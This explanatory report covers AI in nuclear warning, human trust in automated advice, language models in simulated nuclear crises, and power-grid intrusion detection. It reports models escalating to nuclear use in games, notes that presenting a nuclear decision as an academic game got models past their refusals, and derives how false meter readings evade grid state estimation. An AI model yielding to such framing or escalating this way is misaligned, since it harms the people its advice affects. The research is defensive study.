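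A biological attack might leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in equipment also used to make vaccines or beer. Most public work on biological detection therefore involves testing air, sewage or patients for the microbe after its release. Apparently no one has published a test of whether image-search software can detect preparations for either kind of attack.

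### When a warning is also a target list

A country that watches an enemy's launchers for signs of attack is also collecting the information it would need to destroy them. This matters most when the launchers belong to a second-strike force, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack so that a country can retaliate. The government that owns the launchers can't tell whether the satellites overhead are being used for warning or targeting, and that use could change quickly.

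*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known case that such forces are becoming vulnerable. Countries have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, for example by putting missiles in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that more accurate weapons are making hardened targets easier to destroy, while better sensors and faster data processing are making hidden ones easier to find. They concluded that countries should be wary of further cuts to nuclear arsenals, because a smaller force is easier to destroy.

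A government that fears losing its weapons to an attack can respond in several ways, all of which can make a crisis worse. It can disperse its launchers into the countryside, where they are harder to find but also look ready to fire. It can authorise field commanders to launch if they lose contact with the capital, so that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation, but this raises the risk of a launch by mistake. It can also fire early, before it loses the ability to do so.

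Launchers leaving their bases are also a less useful warning sign in a crisis, because a country may disperse them when it fears being attacked. In an invented example, launchers leave their bases in 90% of weeks when a country is preparing an attack and in 1% of other weeks. Under Bayes' rule, seeing them leave multiplies the odds that the country is preparing an attack by 90. But if the country is so afraid during a crisis that it disperses its launchers in 60% of the weeks when it has no plan to fire first, the same sighting multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A program trained on data from quiet years would still treat the sighting as strong evidence during a crisis, when that error is most dangerous.

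Some missiles, including China's DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an attacker hunting for conventional launchers may destroy nuclear ones by accident. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, AI-enabled targeting of nuclear-related infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. They made this argument in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time, cut the defender's communications, or shoot down whatever was launched in reply. Each is very difficult, and the defender can respond with decoys, jamming or more missiles.

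To have a good chance of destroying every launcher in a large mobile force, an attacker must be almost certain of destroying each one. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each. On average five survive, and the chance that none survive is only 0.6%. That chance rises to 37% if the attacker's odds against each launcher are 99%, and to 90% if they are 99.9%. For comparison, the best analysts in the Chinese search found 94% of sites that could not move, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

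The calculation assumes that launchers survive or fail independently, which might not hold if an attacker broke the codes they use to report their positions. Such breakthroughs would strengthen the opposing argument, made in Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has restrained nuclear powers since the 1950s. But AI can also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist calls it a potential "fog of war machine" because it may make deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

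Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, reports that they believe AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous even if deterrence holds, by encouraging arms races and riskier postures and by shortening the time for a response. A government that believes it might lose its second-strike force could take dangerous precautions even if the force is safe, and it can't inspect the enemy's software to find out.

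Submarines are the strongest reason to doubt that a disarming strike will soon be possible. Seawater blocks light and radar within a short distance, so satellites can't follow a submarine at depth, and navies listen for it instead. Machine learning may help to distinguish a quiet engine from whales and shipping, but the sensors still have to be close enough to pick up the sound. If each sensor could detect a submarine within ten kilometres, covering a patrol area of 1 million square kilometres would take more than 3,000 of them. Some fleets are easier to find than others. The US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, often has only one on patrol, so an enemy that found it would have found most of the weapons Britain could use to retaliate.

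Better warning can also calm a crisis. In the same invented example, an observer who sees launchers still in their garages in a quiet week can divide the odds of an attack by about ten. If a satellite then reported a launch, the chance that the alarm was real would be about 0.1%, instead of the 1% calculated earlier. This reassurance applies only to weapons that must move before firing. Missiles in silos can launch within minutes without preparations visible to a satellite, and submarines may already be in position.

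Finding launchers in satellite images reassures the country doing the watching but gives the country being watched more reason to worry. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union partly addressed this problem. Several times a year, each side could ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open at their bases so that its satellites could count them. The other side could then hide the launchers again.

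## Experiments on how people and language models handle warnings and crises

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person reading a machine's output and deciding whether to believe it. Researchers have tested how well people do this on tasks much simpler than missile warning. They have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a nuclear crisis, because the tendencies a model shows in that role might also affect how it summarises events for a leader.

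### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Researchers describe fatal mistakes both by air defence crews that relied on automation and by one that overruled it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recalls two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and its crews habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system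 had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment in 2022 with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge by the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

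Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest this is because people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know a lot understand its limits.

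Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the upper end of this curve is based on few people. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Many participants also had little reason to prefer their own judgement, since the average score in five practice rounds was 2.65, close to the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got every practice round wrong.

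### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the 2022 survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%, after adjustment for factors such as age, sex and practice scores.

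This is encouraging, but the cadets' figure comes from only 20 errors. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and they took the survey three years later, when far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This comparison is doubtful. For the public, the analysis covers 1,592 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580). The rejection rate therefore appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the correct advice, and who were right to keep it.

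Automation bias could be worse in a missile-warning officer than in the experiment's participants. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a good classifier would be right on nearly every track. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen the software classify 10,000 tracks correctly has good grounds for trusting it on the next one.

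The experiment also tested only errors of commission. A filter like Northrop Grumman's would mainly cause errors of omission. To measure these, researchers would have to give participants a filter that occasionally discards a real missile, and count how many of the discarded missiles they find.

### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether a country could gain an advantage by threatening to let a computer launch its nuclear weapons. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike might be bluffing, because the strike would bring retaliation, but a computer programmed to launch would do so regardless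 of the consequences.

The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would give launch authority to a more junior officer in a bunker. It was only partly automatic because that officer still had to act.

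Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed two samples of the British public and 117 British members of parliament. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin threatened an immediate nuclear strike if NATO used them, but kept the final decision himself. In the other, an AI system would launch the nuclear strike automatically when Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The table shows how opinions of the automated threat differed from those of the ordinary one.

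| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39% in both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

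The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to the people who would decide, but those answers are also the hardest to explain. The MPs did not think Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons if a computer was in charge, yet they were less willing to take the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology was unfamiliar, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

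The wording also mattered. In the first survey, respondents read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the later surveys, and in the second one the effect on support for defying the threat was no longer statistically significant. Respondents in every survey read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. A real government would struggle to prove that it had switched on such a system and had kept no secret way to stop it.

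An automatic launcher turns every false alarm that meets its conditions into a nuclear strike. The illustrative sensor used earlier raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. A launcher that relied on that sensor alone would have about a 0.3% chance of a mistaken strike over a 30-day crisis and 3.6% over a year. Schwartz and Horowitz's results suggest why a reckless leader might want such a system, though the two do not recommend it.

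### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have run crisis games with several generations of language models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models control invented countries. Most of those models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they could be. Both papers add that the models' choices depended on how the researchers framed the scenario.

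Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, then ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy, conventional fighting and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne gave each action. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and notified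 only the side whose action it had replaced.

Payne reports that 95% of the games involved the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that 76% escalated to threats against the enemy's homeland. The table converts his percentages for each model into counts. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| | Crossed the tactical-use threshold | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
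|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through the accident rule |

The figures for tactical use may be too high. Payne's scale places a threat of strategic attack at 850, above the threshold of 450 for tactical use. A model that jumped straight from conventional fighting to that threat would count as crossing the tactical threshold even if it had fired no nuclear weapon. Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

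None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even the smallest, though they sometimes reduced the violence when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all moves.

### What deadlines and wording changed

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the tactical threshold on only one of the six sides it played. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold every time. A short test without a deadline would have made it look like the safest of the three models.

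Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The games with deadlines included scenarios about regime survival and the fear of a first strike, which might encourage escalation even without a deadline. A cleaner test would run the same scenario many times with and without the deadline. Still, the result is worrying for missile warning, where the decision always has a deadline.

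Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested how eight models advise on nuclear policy. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and asked each model to recommend one option from a short list. They varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences about threats to that country's survival. They asked each model every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

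The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both nuclear use (1.9%) and no escalation (58%) more often than any other model.

These rates are far lower than Payne's, although both studies tested GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, whereas Payne's models had to defeat an opponent over many turns and had many chances to cross the threshold. Each of his games had a winner, and a nuclear strike could win the game. Some of his prompts also described the leader as unpredictable or warned that an opportunity might not come again. His results are therefore better evidence of how models act when told to win a confrontation than of how they act when asked for advice.

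The advice was unstable, however. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for a third of the prompts no option was chosen more than three times. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so part of the variation may come from the order of the options, which should not affect advice about nuclear weapons.

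The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models. The choice of country had a more consistent effect across models. Seven of them recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect a reasonable view of a weak state with few other ways to deter an attack, or a stereotype from the training text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference would matter to an analyst who asked a model to play North Korea to predict what the country would do.

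The language of a prompt can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models led a nuclear-armed country against a rival without nuclear weapons. The rules made a strike attractive, since it destroyed the rival and won the game without any risk of nuclear retaliation. Every test used the same history up to the tenth round and changed only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

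### From games to a real crisis

A model told that it is playing a game has no reason to treat a launch as real, and people also behave differently when nobody can die. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames played by officers, officials and academics. Schneider and colleagues published the results in 2023. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

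Framing a decision as a game may bypass a model's safeguards. In the Japanese-language study, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to say directly whether a country should launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's moves in a game are therefore weak evidence of how it would answer a real request. But an official who described a real crisis as an exercise might get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

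Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the practical concern is their influence on the people who do. A model that drafts options for a president might leave out concessions, which Payne's models never chose, and the president might not notice the gap. A model that condenses 200 intelligence reports into one page determines which is mentioned first and whether a troop movement is called an exercise or a build-up. These experiments tested recommendations and moves rather than summaries, so it is unknown whether summaries would show the same tendencies.

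Payne's games do provide some evidence about prediction, which is closer to the work of strategic warning. Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on his scale of roughly 1,000, but by 172 when it underestimated the move. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the last turn before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats. A forecaster that learns from past behaviour can be accurate on nearly every turn and still miss the attack, because the attack breaks with that behaviour.

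Besides giving leaders earlier warning, AI could plausibly help in a crisis if a language model suggested innocent explanations that frightened advisers had overlooked. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified the possibility that both sides were mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway. A leader could use a model's diagnosis without following its recommendation, as long as the software presents them separately.

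That help would be most useful in the days before an attack, when there is time to check a model's claims. In the few minutes after a satellite reports a launch, a leader may not have time to read even a good list of alternative explanations.

### Designing the screen

Officers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's. All participants in the aircraft experiments did this, so the results can't show how much it helps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. This need not take much time in a warning centre. One officer could assess the sensor data without the software while another used it, and they could then compare their conclusions.

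Showing how reliable the software is can help, provided that the information is accurate. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. The 702 members of the public matched to the cadets hardly distinguished between the two descriptions, although the full sample of about 9,000 did. The researchers had made the advice equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on the advice's accuracy. An unchecked confidence score on a warning screen could mislead officers in the same way. Long explanations are not a safe substitute, because Romeo and Conti found that explanations that take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

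Drills could include wrong advice from the software, followed by immediate feedback. The link between practice scores and switching offers some support for this, though skilled people may have needed advice less. Drills in which the software fails to raise an alarm would also help a warning centre measure errors of omission.

For language models, Jensen and colleagues recommend that evaluators repeat each question, shuffle the options, vary the countries involved and check whether the options leave out answers the model would otherwise give. Software for crisis advisers could do the same and show all the answers. If five runs produced three different recommendations, the leader should be told. Five matching answers would offer only limited reassurance, because runs of the same model are not independent checks. A better check would be to ask an adviser who has not seen the model's answer.

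## Detecting intruders in a power grid's control systems

Power grid defenders often have far longer to notice an attack than a missile-warning crew does, because an intruder usually has to explore the network for weeks or months before causing damage. This exploration leaves traces, but in several attacks the defenders missed them, either because nobody was monitoring the network or because the intruder's activity looked like ordinary work.

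### What defenders could see, and when

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, studied the case in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The intruders entered the office networks through infected e-mail attachments, stole passwords, and used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control systems. They then took over operators' workstations and opened the breakers with the software the operators used every day. Press reports suggested that nobody was continuously monitoring the control networks for intruders.

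A second attack caused an outage in and around Kyiv in December 2016. The malware had probably been in the utility's network for about six months, according to the consultancy West Monroe. Security researchers later found that it could send commands to breakers without a person working the operators' screens.

Intruders in the United States have so far prepared for damage rather than caused it. According to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon has entered the office networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases so that it could attack operational technology (OT) during a major crisis. The group prefers to use stolen but valid accounts and the tools already on its victims' computers. CISA (2024), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least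 five years.

One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. It had begun installing monitoring software from the industrial security company Dragos in August 2023 but learned of the intrusion only when the FBI called that November, according to CyberInsider. Dragos (2025) reports in its own case study that the software then confirmed the intruders were moving between computers close to the control network. This shows that monitoring can help an investigation, but not that it would have detected the intruders before the FBI called. MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article credits the separation between the utility's networks with keeping the intruders out of its operational technology. That separation was probably incomplete, because Dragos lists mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems.

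On 29 December 2025, attackers intent only on destruction hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturer in Poland. At the farms, they disabled the devices that relay readings and commands. The farms kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a minister who thought the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. However, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concludes that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. The minister's figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the larger plant.

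| Target | Earliest known trace | When the attack came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | More than six months earlier | When the power went out |
| Littleton utility | February 2023 | November 2023, when the FBI called |
| Larger Polish heat plant | March 2025 | 29 December, when security software blocked a destructive program |
| Polish wind and solar farms | 8 December 2025, when intruders changed settings on an operator's computer | 29 December, when grid companies lost contact |
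| Smaller Polish heat plant | 18 December 2025 | After the turbine stopped on 29 December |

Security software at the larger heat plant had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords months before the attack. The activity continued, and in July an intruder copied the plant's entire database of user accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the intruder active in the spring and summer also carried out the December attack.

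The staff at the smaller plant did not at first realise they had been attacked. The steam turbine stopped during maintenance, and they blamed a contractor's mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information, but CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated for more than three months. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* shows that the attackers had come from a wind farm. They had crossed a private mobile-data network, which the industry treated as secure, to a controller at the plant that still had its factory password.

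Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group, with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Record reports that the attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to the Russian service in July 2026, but that CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

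### Learning what normal traffic looks like

An anomaly detector for a control network usually works from a copy of the traffic, so that it cannot slow or crash fragile equipment. It learns the normal pattern over a few weeks, then scores each new message or connection by how far it departs from that pattern. This method suits control traffic better than office traffic because a control centre requests the same readings from the same substations every few seconds, all year.

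The smaller Polish plant would have been a good test of intrusion detection. The attackers entered a controller installed to exchange data with the grid company. From 18 December they used it to try passwords on the plant's firewall and to search the network for industrial equipment, doing much of the searching on a Sunday. A detector with a record of the controller's usual contacts should have flagged this activity more than a week before the turbine stopped.

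A short list of permitted connections would have been enough to detect that without machine learning. CERT Polska recommends such lists, as well as monitoring for departures from the expected pattern. Machine learning is more useful where nobody knows what the list should contain. An engineer at Littleton told Dragos that simply seeing which addresses should or should not be communicating was "huge".

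The intruders at the larger Polish plant were much harder to detect. They connected through the same intermediate computers as the staff, with the same remote-desktop software, and in the spring they worked mostly during business hours, so few individual connections would have looked strange. Volt Typhoon's methods create a further problem, because a detector installed after the intruders have arrived will learn to treat their activity as normal.

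Hostile events are also rare, so Bayes' rule works against the detector. As an illustration, suppose a control network produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is caused by a real intrusion. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking a day's alarms takes more than 800 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million harmless events.

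Grid defenders can reduce this problem in a way that missile-warning crews cannot. The 10 hostile events probably come from one intruder, and catching any one of them may be enough to reveal the intruder. If engineers raise the threshold until the detector catches only 30% of hostile events but wrongly flags just 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, false alarms fall to about 100 a day. The chance of catching at least one of the 10 hostile events is still 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

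That figure assumes the detector's misses are independent, which they may not be. If the intruder uses a valid password and a permitted connection each time, the detector may miss all 10 events for the same reason. Software can also group alarms by device, so that an analyst reviews one suspicious controller instead of 300 suspicious messages. This makes the work manageable but does not help find an intruder who triggers no alarms.

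### Checking the readings against physics

Electricity obeys known laws, so a control centre can also check whether its readings are physically consistent. Operators already do this to catch broken meters. Their software estimates the grid's state, which in a simplified model consists of the voltage angles, or how far the alternating voltage at each substation lags behind the voltage at a reference point. The angles determine the power flow on every line:

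z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state, H is a table of numbers that describes how the lines connect, and e is measurement error. There are more readings than unknowns, so the software can find the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain:

r = z − Hx̂

A large residual means that at least one reading is wrong.

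Suppose that three substations, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by identical lines. In this model, the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The meters show 30 megawatts from A to B, 50 from A to C and 20 from B to C. These readings agree, so the residual is zero. If an intruder changes the A–C reading to 80, the best-fitting flows become 40, 70 and 30, in the same order. Each reading is now 10 megawatts away from its estimate, and the alarm sounds. The alarm can't show which reading is false, because all three discrepancies are the same size.

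If the intruder also changes the B–C reading from 20 to 50, the three readings become 30, 80 and 50, which agree with each other. The residual is zero again, so the control centre accepts the false readings.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter proved the general result in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change to the state. The best estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

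(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so no threshold can separate the false readings from genuine ones. Liu and colleagues also showed that with m readings and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always falsify readings in this way. In the triangle, m is 3 and n is 2, so two meters are enough.

The proof also suggests a defence. If the operator can protect as many well-chosen meters from tampering as there are unknowns, any change to the estimated state would require a change in at least one of their readings, which the attacker can't make. In the triangle, two protected meters would be enough. A real grid may have thousands of unknowns, and securing that many meters in unattended substations is expensive.

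A learned detector adds information that the flow equations leave out, mainly about how readings change over time. In the example, the false readings imply that demand at C jumped from 70 to 130 megawatts and that B went from drawing 10 to supplying 20. Both changes are consistent with the equations, but a model trained on years of records would flag them as very unlikely. An attacker could respond by changing the readings one megawatt at a time over an evening, which would look more like demand rising on a cold night. The detector might also flag a genuine change that was absent from its training records, such as the sudden loss of a large factory.

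Nothing published about the attacks in Ukraine or Poland suggests that the intruders used consistent false readings. In Ukraine in 2015, the breakers really were open, so accurate readings would have satisfied the equations. Checking readings against the equations can show whether they agree with each other, but not whether the person who opened a breaker had permission. In Poland, the attackers reached the devices that relay readings from the farms and could perhaps have falsified the readings, but they destroyed the devices instead.

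### Test scores from a small water plant

Researchers cannot attack a working power grid to test their software, and utilities rarely release data from real intrusions. Researchers therefore test many detectors on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small but fully working water plant built as a test bed at a university in Singapore. Its builders recorded readings every second for 11 days and attacked the plant 36 times during the last four.

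Jun Inoue and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017), trained a neural network on data from the system's normal operation and tested it on data that included attacks. About 98% of the moments the network flagged were during an attack, and it flagged about 68% of all attack moments.

The 98% precision would not carry over to a real plant, because attacks took up about 12% of the test period, far more than any utility would expect. Together, the two scores imply that the network wrongly flagged a little under 0.2% of harmless seconds. In a plant that nobody was attacking, that rate would produce roughly 150 seconds of false alarms a day, and the detector's precision would be zero because every alarm would be false.

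Many later papers report much higher scores, partly because they use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags one second of an attack, the rule counts every second of that attack as detected, on the grounds that one alarm is enough to alert an operator. But detectors that flag moments at random can also score well under this rule.

Suppose every attack lasts 10 minutes and a program flags 1% of all seconds at random. It has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of flagging at least one second of a given attack, and point adjustment then counts the whole attack as detected. If attacks make up 12% of the time, the program's F1 score, a standard average of precision and the share of attack time caught, would be about 96%, compared with about 2% without the adjustment.

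In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), Siwon Kim and colleagues showed that random scores matched or beat many published detectors under point adjustment on real test data, including SWaT. Saquib Sarfraz and colleagues found in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) that very simple methods did as well as elaborate neural networks on several of the usual data sets. A utility choosing a detector would learn more from how many separate attacks it caught, how soon it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised in a week without attacks than from point-adjusted scores.

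### Why automatic response is harder than detection

A grid's protection relays already operate without human approval, and nobody wants to change that. But a relay measures a short circuit directly, and engineers can calculate in advance how it should respond. An intrusion detector infers an intruder's presence from indirect signs, and most of its alarms are false.

Disconnecting a suspicious device may also cause the disruption the attacker wanted. In Poland, the main damage at the wind and solar farms was lost contact between the sites and the grid companies. A defence that cut those links on suspicion would have had the same effect, although the companies could have restored the links more easily. An attacker who knew about such a defence could trigger it on purpose.

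The decision can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that disconnecting would prevent, and D the harm done by disconnecting for nothing. Automatic disconnection is worthwhile only if

p × L > (1 − p) × D

In the earlier example, p was about 0.1%, so L would have to be roughly 1,000 times D. If p were 90%, L could be as little as a ninth of D.

The automatic defence that worked in Poland had a high p and a low D. Its p was high because the security software at the larger heat plant watched decoy files that no ordinary program had a reason to change. Its D was low because stopping one program on an office computer rarely harms anyone if the alarm is false. Antivirus software had failed to recognise the attackers' destructive program, but the security software stopped it on more than 100 computers when it began to alter the decoys. A slightly modified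 version of the program failed later that day. The security software did not protect a server that the attackers started from a separate operating system, and they overwrote parts of its disks.

Human responders face the same kinds of trade-off. Staff at the smaller plant restored their controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. They began at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until after 10.

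E-ISAC and SANS recommend two measures that don't depend on AI. The first is a step between watching and disconnecting. When operators suspect that an intruder controls a machine, they can temporarily block its commands while they investigate, then restore control from machines they trust. In Ukraine, this could have stopped the intruders from opening more breakers, without itself cutting off any customers. But operators can't send commands from the blocked machines either, which would matter if a line failed in the meantime. The second measure is to limit each workstation to one part of the grid, so that an intruder who takes it over can't black out the rest.

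An AI system could make the pause more precise, for example by blocking only commands that would open several breakers at once. But its designers would need to test it on storms and other emergencies, when operators may have good reason to send those commands.

### The US Energy Department's programmes

The Energy Department's cybersecurity office has begun Project Armor, a five-year effort to strengthen critical energy sites through assessments and better physical and digital security. The project is central to the office's April 2026 strategic plan, according to MeriTalk (2026). The public description gives aims but no results, and much of the work seems to be ordinary security. That may be the better investment, because the attackers in Poland got much of their access through default passwords and logins without multi-factor authentication.

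Argonne National Laboratory and other national laboratories have developed a model of the power grid that uses AI more directly. Duane Verner, who manages energy security work at Argonne, said in November 2026 that in demonstrations the model had done calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. MeriTalk's report of his claim gives no accuracy figure and does not identify the calculations or the utilities' software.

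Speed would help with planning for failures. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs of line failures. If ordinary software took one second to simulate each pair, checking them all would take nearly six days. Software 4,000 times faster would take about two minutes. At that speed, checking all 166 million combinations of three failures would take about 11.5 hours instead of more than five years.

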